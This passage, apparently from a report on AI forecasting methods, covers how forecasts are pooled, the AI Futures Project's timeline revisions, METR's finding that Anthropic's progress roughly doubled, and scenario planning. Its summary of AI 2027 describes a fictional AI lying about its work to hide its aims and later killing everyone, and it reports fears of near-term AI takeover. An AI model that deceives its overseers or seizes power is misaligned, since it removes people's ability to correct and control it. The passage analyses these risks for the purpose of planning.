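Gruetzemacher traveled to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries for his doctoral work, according to his profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. A full application of the framework would need forecasting specialists, a large number of AI experts and enough time to question the experts individually. Most of this work would have to be repeated for the next round. Gruetzemacher thought AI companies and well-funded nonprofits could manage this more easily than universities, since they can pay experts or ask their own employees. But employees of one company may share its assumptions about which route will succeed, and he acknowledged that biased access to experts weakens the method.

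The facilitators have a great deal of influence. They choose what each expert sees, write the questions, combine the answers and decide which technologies remain on the map. Two careful teams could produce different maps from the same interviews, and the final probabilities would then depend partly on which team did the work. Giving two teams the same material and comparing their maps would show how serious this problem is. The test would be expensive, but it could be done before the technologies arrive.

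Distillation can also hide disagreement. Suppose half the experts in the earlier example think that B depends on A and the other half think the two are independent. Averaging the two results gives a 52% chance of an open route, which is a reasonable summary if both halves deserve equal trust. But the average hides the disagreement about B, which further study of B might settle. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers benefit more from structured disagreement than from consensus, and that they need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. A team following this advice would publish both versions of the map.

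Gruetzemacher saw the reliance on experts as a weakness but also a strength, because experts can at least reason about a technology that has no past data. He cited the view that only people working closely on advanced AI may be qualified to forecast it, and suggested that a deliberately biased sample of them might sometimes be desirable.

That last suggestion is risky. Nobody has shown that the earlier dates he collected at the conference on human-level AI were more accurate than the other respondents' dates. Familiarity with a technology may help people judge which developments depend on others without helping them predict dates. If so, specialists should judge those links, as they do in the framework, but the dates should come from people with a record of accurate forecasts.

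Experts can also be wrong when data are available. The 2018 survey showed respondents an OpenAI chart in which the compute used to train landmark AI systems doubled every 3.5 months. According to Gruetzemacher, AI experts generally expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would have multiplied the compute by about 20 billion. Critics had already pointed out that the cost of computing was falling much too slowly for anyone to pay for such growth. Training compute has since grown about fourfold a year, compared with the nearly elevenfold the chart implied. A well-run distillation might have prevented the mistake if the facilitator had thought to show the experts the cost figures alongside the chart.

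### The missing accuracy test

Gruetzemacher didn't claim his method was more accurate than others. He noted that nobody had compared Delphi panels, prediction markets and superforecasters on technology forecasts, and that academic tests of Delphi had often used students instead of experts. His case for using judgment where data are thin therefore depends on the alternatives being weak, because there is little direct evidence that experts forecast well.

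He proposed a pilot that would include some events due within one to three years. Accurate forecasts could justify funding a larger version. If the forecasts were no better than those of existing methods, he wanted to consider whether the process had helped planners in other ways. This is reasonable for a method meant to improve planning, but whoever runs the pilot should decide beforehand what would count as help, because otherwise almost any result could pass as a success.

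Such a pilot would mostly test the forecasts for the nearest technologies, which come from established methods. The new part of the method calculates later dates from judged links between technologies, and a three-year trial could check few of those dates. The agenda leaves open whether accurate near-term forecasts would be evidence that the longer-range ones are accurate too. Gruetzemacher suggested trying the method outside AI, where results might come sooner. A team could map a field in which several linked technologies are expected within a few years, then compare its forecasts with a simpler set that uses the same component dates but treats every technology as independent. If the judged links didn't improve the forecasts, there would be little reason to collect them.

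## Combining methods and revising the forecast

Gruetzemacher's maps join forecasts of different technologies. More often, forecasters have several forecasts of the same event, from different people or methods, and want a single probability. They have to choose a formula for combining the forecasts, decide how much weight to give each one, and update the result when new evidence arrives.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

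Suppose one forecaster gives an Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 20%. The simplest combination is a weighted average,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights the result is 55%. For a forecast over many dates, the forecaster repeats the calculation at each date, as AI Impacts does with its survey answers.

Another common formula averages odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 90% corresponds to odds of 9 and 20% to odds of 0.25. The formula is

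combined odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

With equal weights this is the geometric mean, √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, and odds of 1.5 correspond to a probability of 60%.

The two formulas differ most when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%. For forecasts of 50% and 1%, averaging the probabilities gives 25.5%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If the 1% forecast drops to 0.1%, the average of the probabilities falls by less than half a percentage point, but the geometric mean of the odds falls to about 3%. A single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, whatever the others are. People are careless with very small probabilities, so anyone who uses the geometric mean of odds should check the extreme answers first.

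Averaging probabilities makes sense if one forecaster has the right picture of the world and each forecaster's weight is the chance that theirs is the right one. If the forecasters broadly share a picture but judge the evidence differently, averaging odds makes more sense.

The two formulas also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose both forecasters learn of a result that had an 80% chance of occurring if an Automated Coder arrives by 2030 and a 20% chance otherwise. This multiplies each forecaster's odds by four, which moves 90% to 97% and 20% to 50%. The geometric mean of odds rises from 1.5 (60%) to 6 (86%), whether the forecasters combine their forecasts before or after updating. Averaging probabilities gives 83% if they combine first, but 74% if they update first and keep equal weights.

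The mistake was keeping the weights equal after the news, to which the first forecaster had given a 74% chance and the second only 32%. The first should now get about 70% of the weight, which makes the average 83% whether the forecasts are combined before or after updating. Forecasters who mix several models should likewise shift weight toward the models under which the new evidence was more likely.

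### Weights and shared evidence

Ideally, forecasters would weight each method by its past accuracy. Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI, so in practice forecasters base the weights on their judgment of which method is more trustworthy.

Forecasts that share data also deserve less combined weight than their number suggests. If all of them are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts are worth

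n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at zero, three forecasts are worth three. With ρ at 0.8, three are worth 1.15 and a hundred are worth 1.25.

Combining independent evidence should move the forecast as well as narrow its error. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, study independent evidence, and arrive at 70%. Someone with both sets of evidence would multiply the two likelihood ratios and arrive at 84%. If both forecasters had studied the same chart, the right answer would be 70%. Either kind of average gives 70% in both cases, so averages are too cautious when the evidence is independent.

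Most timeline forecasts in 2026 draw on largely overlapping evidence. The AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizon as an input, forecasters on Metaculus read about both, and the experts on survey panels follow the same news. Agreement between a model, a crowd and a panel is therefore much weaker support than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

### Different events

Neither formula works on forecasts of different events. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait. She counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace on relevant benchmarks, a threshold she calls arbitrary. A much weaker milestone, adequacy, requires only that AI could make some progress,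 however slow, without people.

Averaging forecasts makes sense only when they predict the same event under the same conditions. The midpoint between the 2023 survey's dates for high-level machine intelligence and for the full automation of labor falls in the early 2080s, which isn't a sensible date for either. Adamczewski could pool the two sets of answers only because he thought they were about the same event. Similarly, a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown shouldn't be averaged with a market price, which reflects the chance of one.

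Forecasters can still check their estimates for related events against one another. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do everything an Automated Coder can, so it can't be more likely than the coder to exist by any given date. If a forecaster gives the researcher a 40% chance of existing by 2028 and the coder a 30% chance, at least one of those estimates is wrong.

### Three routes to the Automated Coder

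The AI Futures Project, a small group, combined methods in its August 2026 forecast. Lifland and colleagues set their model's threshold for an Automated Coder in three ways, using METR's time horizon, coding uplift, and revenue.

For the revenue method, the forecasters fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guessed how much annual revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder, and read the required score off the curve. Because the curve relates revenue to capability rather than to time, the forecast date still changes if data center construction slows or research speeds up. Revenue also depends on a company's profit margins and how many chips it devotes to customers, neither of which the curve includes. Anthropic's revenue had grown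 tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow, and their median estimate of the current rate was five to seven times a year.

Each author chose weights for the three methods, and the model used them to average the probabilities from the methods' distributions. Uplift got the most weight, partly because its target value is the clearest. According to the AI Futures Project, uplift also seems to grow more steadily with effective compute than the time horizon does, and it reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does.

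The three methods gave nearly the same date. This struck Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs without working out where they led, and it made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the date, but weaker evidence than he suggested when he called the methods independent. The same person guessed all the inputs, and the same model supplied the growth in compute and the effect of AI on research, so an error in a shared part of the model would have moved all three dates together. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the result of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift inputs.

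The authors then adjusted the model's results. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because events had so far followed *AI 2027* at about three quarters of its speed. Lifland again moved his later to allow for unknown mistakes and a shortage of data. Brendan Halstead, publishing his first forecast with the group, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. It gave him probabilities of about 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he cut to 60% and 80%. For the time from an Automated Coder to TED-AI, he changed the simulations directly. Because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production, he randomly capped this time in each run at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped. In a quarter of the runs, he also set a minimum of six months to allow for unforeseen delays.

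The final judgments for the Automated Coder, assuming that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts' early dates are within five months of one another, but their late dates are forty years apart. The forecasters largely agree that an Automated Coder could come very soon, but disagree about what happens if it doesn't. Someone preparing for the earliest plausible date could use any of the three forecasts.

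Lifland gives a 50% probability by January 2030, Halstead 60% and Kokotajlo just under 90%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 66%, and averaging the odds gives about 70%. The choice of formula matters little here because none of the three probabilities is close to certainty. Since the forecasters share a model and talk to one another, the average reflects little more information than any one of their forecasts.

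### How the dates moved before November 2026

The project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later since it published *AI 2027*. The table gives medians, but the first row is for a harder milestone than the others.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
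| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecast moved to later dates in December 2025 mainly because of fixes to the model, not because of events. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) shows that Kokotajlo was uneasy about the change. He felt strongly that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but decided that his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly followed the model. Evidence from the next eleven months favored his intuition.

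New data prompted the April 2026 revision. METR had released version 1.1 of its test, and recent models had stayed on the faster trend. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting automated research even sooner than they did. Both forecasters' median dates for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

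Others had been moving the opposite way in 2025. In August, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, but it hadn't happened. He expected that automation that early would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough.

Forecasters can revise often, but they should not expect the next revision to raise or lower their probability on average. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of news, each weighted by how likely that news is. For example, if a forecaster at 40% expects a test result to move the forecast to either 70% or 25%, the first result must have a one in three chance. A forecaster who thinks the chance is one in two should already be at 47.5%.

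A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that someone is updating too slowly. Cotra came close to admitting this in March 2026. In January she had predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in April, August and November. Three revisions are too few to prove a bias, especially since the one before them lengthened the timelines, but the last was very large.

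### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revision followed from a single investigation. Between mid-August and the end of October 2026, METR placed a small team inside Anthropic, whose combined hours came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

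METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

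When models from all developers were included, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its own scores the better guide. The gap between the estimates matters to forecasters because 1.4 times is much less surprising than the higher figure.

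METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. The removed material includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers have to take the 80% figure on trust.

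The documents available to METR supported the main figure. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the July models had posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

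Data on unreleased models revealed the change more clearly than public data would have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who plots only released models can argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise improved at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument very hard to defend. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and noted that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

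### Cotra's reading

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She compared it with a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy, which is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had written in its filing for a stock offering that it "may imminently meet" this condition, but Cotra thought it already had.

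Cotra's larger worry was that the acceleration could compound. She estimated that researchers would have to work about ten times faster to double the pace of progress. If they are already that much faster, the next models will arrive sooner, make researchers faster still, and so on. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The word "naive" is an important qualification, because the process compounds only if the extra research labor outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and METR's findings don't show whether it does. Even so, Cotra's position has moved far from the median of 2050 in her biological anchors report.

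### Filtering the simulations

In its November 10 response, the AI Futures Project took METR's figures to imply that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A pace of 1.9 is a gain of 0.9 over the old rate, and AI's 80% share of that gain is about 0.7. The result is sensitive to both inputs. With the all-developer pace of 1.4, AI alone would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, near the top of what Greenblatt had expected. With a pace of 1.9 and only half the gain due to AI, the figure would be 1.45.

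In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues left the model and its input distributions unchanged and kept only the simulated futures in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's figure. They then read the dates of later milestones from the remaining runs.

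If 4% of 10,000 runs reach that pace, at most 400 remain. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Their AI typically already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, and it then sped up its own improvement.

Requiring the runs to also match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but most of the runs that passed the first filter rose even faster.

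The authors compared the filtered model with several simple extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model filtered for 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, continuing at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Software research uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
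| Researchers' own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The second and third rows have two dates each. For research taste, the date depends on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the inputs. For uplift per point, the date is July if AI was giving no meaningful help a year earlier, and December if the employees' reports are accurate. The last row rests on self-reports alone. METR (2026) had already found, in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that the company's staff survey was too small, too coarse and too dependent on its framing to provide much evidence.

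All the forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters' individual estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

### Whether to filter a surprised model or rebuild it

Filtering is the correct way to update if the model's structure is right and only its inputs are uncertain. An observation that had a 4% probability under the model isn't enough to reject it by itself, because a group that makes many predictions will see some unlikely outcomes. But it should reduce confidence in the model relative to any alternative under which the observation was more likely.

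Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the forecaster trusted the model at 80% and left 20% for the possibility that it lacked something important. An acceleration of 1.7 had a 4% chance under the model and a 30% chance if something important was missing. After observing that acceleration, the forecaster should lower their trust in the model that produced the filtered date from 80% to about 35% (0.8 × 0.04 / [0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30]).

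The filter can also favor the wrong explanation. It keeps the runs that reach 1.7, and in this model most of those runs have AI with excellent research taste. If the real cause was something the model omits or handles badly, the remaining runs would match the present for the wrong reason and then diverge from reality.

Treating 1.7 as exact adds to the problem, since METR itself allowed for anything from 1.3 to 3 in the total. A gentler filter would weight each run by how likely METR's result would be if that run were true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of runs have an acceleration of 1.2, 26% have 1.4 and 4% have 1.7, and that METR's result is 30% as likely in the first group as in the third, and 60% as likely in the second as in the third. The weights then become about 52%, 38% and 10%. Whenever a measurement is noisy and the model gave lower values much more probability,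 a large part of that probability should stay on those values, but the hard filter removes all of it.

The forecasters did not rely on the filter alone. They also began looking for errors in the model's inputs and structure, but they described this work as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. A rebuilt model should at least explain the path from 1.2 to 1.7 without treating it as a rare accident, and then make testable predictions for the first months of 2027. Until then, the filtered date is best read as what the old model implies if METR's figure is exactly right. The simple extrapolations, which give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, depend less on a model that has just performed badly, although most of them use data from the same company.

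### The evidence from Google DeepMind

Anthropic is only one company, and its competitor Google DeepMind had just reported the opposite. In October 2026 Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

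Both findings can be true. Anthropic may use AI more heavily in research, or have better internal models for it. The companies also measured progress on different indexes, and neither has released enough data for outsiders to put them on the same scale. But if AI of this quality generally doubled the pace of research, a laboratory with models almost as good should have noticed some speedup. METR's lower figure for all developers together is consistent with a real but uneven acceleration.

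DeepMind's position became less clear a few weeks later. In an interview reported by The News International on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI may be supplying a growing share of the effort needed to keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find, or he may have been describing gains that came after the report. Forecasters shouldn't revise their forecasts much because of an interview remark, which is weaker evidence than a measured index.

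### Skeptics and later revisions

Of the economists who examined the acceleration's causes, Karthik Tadepalli changed course most openly. He first published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. Then, on November 22, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were updating too quickly. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause, but he considered compute for experiments a likely one. If so, researchers would have produced more because they had more chips to test ideas on, and AI would deserve less of the credit. How long the company could keep adding chips at that rate would also matter.

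His other objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research but doubt that it will then quickly master everything else, because that may require data from fields where judging success is slow or difficult. METR studied only AI research, so its findings should not change anyone's mind on this point. The objection applies more strongly to the 35% to 65% for TED-AI than to the date for the researcher, and the project concedes that its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly.

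Mowshowitz thinks the shift toward earlier dates was right but also worried about overreaction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if none existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. The same review of reactions reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

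These views were unusual compared with forecasts made before the assessment. In the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast at some point by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR's estimate of a doubling should raise both numbers, but it doesn't settle the question because it concerns one company and a smaller factor.

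The AI Futures Project's November dates all assume that neither governments nor companies will deliberately slow AI down, but the chance of a slowdown has grown as the forecasts have shortened. Nardo (2026) argued on December 1 in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that politics, geopolitics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that people who forecast its technical progress well have a much poorer record on those subjects. If that is right, it is becoming harder to forecast whether a slowdown will happen than to forecast the dates that assume it won't.

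## Turning forecasts into scenarios and plans

A government that accepts a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 still has to decide how to respond, and the date alone is little help. A scenario adds an account of how one development leads to the next, who will face decisions along the way, and what they are likely to know at the time. It also describes early events that would suggest the scenario is coming true. For example, if companies in the scenario keep their best models for internal use before anything dramatic happens in public, officials can't rely on public products for warning.

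### Two older approaches

Gruetzemacher traces scenario methods to military war games, which commanders came to value during the Allied preparations for D-Day. After the war, RAND developed scenario techniques in the United States, and French public planners independently developed similar ones.

The best-known approach uses stories. It began at RAND, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it popular in the 1970s. Planners assume that a business decision depends on interconnected economic, technological, political and social factors, so they write several hypothetical series of events and look for the points where the company would have to choose. An oil company might write one story in which exporting countries cut supply and another in which oil stays plentiful, then ask whether a planned refinery would make money in both.

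The other approach, which RAND developed in the 1960s, adjusts trends for possible events. In trend-impact analysis, forecasters extrapolate a trend, list events that could change it, estimate the probability and effect of each event, and recalculate. Cross-impact analysis also considers how each event would affect the probability of the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trend reaches an AI milestone in 2030. A chip shortage has a 20% chance and would delay the milestone by two years. A better training method has a 10% chance and would bring it forward by one year. For the cross-impact version, assume that a chip shortage would push researchers to save computing power, raising the chance of the better method to 30%.

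| Milestone arrives | What happens | Events independent | Events linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Better method only | 8% | 8% |
| 2030 | Neither | 72% | 72% |
| 2031 | Both | 2% | 6% |
| 2032 | Disruption only | 18% | 14% |

This approach gives probabilities for when events will happen, but only for events that somebody thought to list. It can also take a lot of work. One commercial version, INTERAX, relied on a continuing Delphi study of nearly 500 experts to update about 100 possible events and 50 trend forecasts. Stories take less work and can include political choices that are hard to express as numbers. Gruetzemacher tried to get the benefits of both with scenario maps.

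### Writing *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a story in the first tradition, but it is full of figures. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They extrapolated trends and also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a form of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

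Much of the story's background comes from extrapolation. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. In late 2025, the fictional American company OpenBrain is building data centers that could train a model with 10²⁸ operations in 150 days. The notes contain forecasts that readers can check. In mid-2025, AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores 70%. By early 2026, AI would be making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster.

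Forecasters can't use trends to predict what a president or a chief executive will do, so exercises are most useful for the parts of a scenario that depend on such decisions. The exercises show what informed people choose in an imagined crisis, although the players have much less to lose than real officials would.

In the story, OpenBrain automates coding and then most of its research, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's researchers later find evidence that their AI has lied about work that could expose its real aims. The company and senior officials must decide whether to continue or go back to a less capable model, with a Chinese competitor only months behind. In the "race" ending, they continue, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, outside researchers help build a superintelligence that people can control, but a small committee of company and government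 leaders ends up with enormous power.

The authors wrote the race ending first and say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome. They added the second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Readers therefore shouldn't assume the two endings are equally likely. The split may be the most useful part of the scenario for a planner, because it identifies a decision, the few people who would make it and the pressure they would face.

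### The case for slow adoption

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they expect the effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

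They divide progress into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and most of these limits lie outside the AI, so a better model doesn't remove them. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* also gives the example of self-driving cars, which drove well in demonstrations long before companies could trust them to carry passengers without a driver.

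The two scenarios therefore differ on where progress happens. According to *Lab vs. Life*, superintelligence in *AI 2027* develops in relative isolation in a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect research and real-world use to shape each other at every step.

Narayanan and Kapoor support their view with figures on how people use AI. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. They also dismiss the statistic that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, since people will try a heavily publicized product out of curiosity. ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million.

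The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks because a product change removed the barrier to using thinking models almost at once. Their use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Barriers such as medical liability will take longer to remove. The adoption figures also don't show which account is right, because *AI 2027* also describes agents struggling to find widespread use in mid-2025. The two accounts diverge only later, when AI in the scenario becomes good enough to do most AI research.

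Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor focus on that later period. *ai is not normal technology* accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, argues that if transformative AI takes the form of autonomous agents, "adoption" is the wrong way to think about its spread. The pace would then depend much more on the agents' goals and abilities than on how quickly firms reorganized.

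Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't overcome external bottlenecks by improving its own design. They also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to AI that recursively improves itself. METR has found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, which makes that second claim much harder to defend. The finding doesn't refute the first claim, since METR measured research inside one company. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

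They decline to write their own scenario. Asked what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025. They think human and political choices leave radically different futures open in later decades, and that detailed scenario forecasts make sense only for people who already share the outlook of *AI 2027*. They give planners less to work with as a result, but they do recommend building institutions that can absorb surprises and concentrating on how people deploy AI, where there are many chances to intervene.

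### The cost of detail

A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. The probability that every step of a story happens is

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all the earlier steps)

A story's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the ones before, so the whole story can't be more probable than any one of its parts. If a story has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps it is about 11%. If the five-step story ends in a decision that is equally likely to go either way, each ending has a probability of about 16%. Yet many readers find a vivid, detailed story more believable than a bare outline of it.

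The outcome of an improbable story can still be probable, because other paths may lead to it. Suppose the five steps end in a Superhuman AI Researcher and have a 33% chance of all happening. If there is still a 40% chance of getting one by the same date when the story fails, the total probability is 33% + 0.67 × 40%, or about 60%. A mistake in one step is therefore a good reason to doubt the story, but often a weaker reason to doubt its outcome.

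Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario describes only one of many possible futures. They call the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They wrote in detail anyway because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Working out a complete story made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. Concrete predictions also let people judge years later who was right. They invited critics to write competing scenarios and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best.

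### Planning for several futures

Sarma and colleagues at RAND want government agencies to treat AGI forecasts as defense planners treat contingencies, by preparing for several AI futures, including some with very short timelines. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and needs preparation.

A familiar argument favors planning mainly around early dates. Being unprepared for transformative AI in the early 2030s could cause severe harm, while the experts and testing facilities that a government paid for in the 2020s would still be useful if it arrived in 2050. But the review also warns that badly designed rules can favor large companies over new ones and obstruct defensive uses of AI, and that nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Taken to extremes, an appeal to catastrophe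 would justify almost any expense. The review therefore recommends beginning with measures that help in every scenario, such as technical staff in government, the ability to test AI systems, and continuous monitoring. If a measure makes sense only for particular dates, as strict near-term safety requirements do, policymakers should state that assumption and plan to revisit it.

The review suggests two observable triggers for revisiting plans based on long timelines: AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. The first may be close. If the best models can already complete tasks that take a person a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November 2026, they would reach two-week tasks around March 2027. But models do much worse on employees' real work than on METR-style tasks, so an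 agency would have to specify the kind of project and the success rate in advance. The second trigger is harder to observe, because AI companies hold the data and "50% of research" could mean half the tasks, half the hours or half the value.

Sarma and colleagues warn against using such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but none of these alone changed policy dramatically. A trigger, as they use the term, only obliges people to reconsider. That keeps officials from being bound to a response that no longer fits, but it also makes it easy for them to meet without changing anything. An agency could reduce this risk by naming in advance who must decide and by when.

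In the holistic framework, forecasts should also show how a decision would change the odds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability has a 25% chance of appearing within two years, and that officials would have a 60% chance of failing to notice it in time without a testing center and a 20% chance with one. The center then lowers the chance of an unnoticed arrival from 15% to 5%. If the capability had only a 10% chance of appearing, the center would lower it from 6% to 2%. An official who can't decide between 10% and 25% can therefore support the center without settling the forecast first, provided that a reduction of four percentage points is worth the cost.

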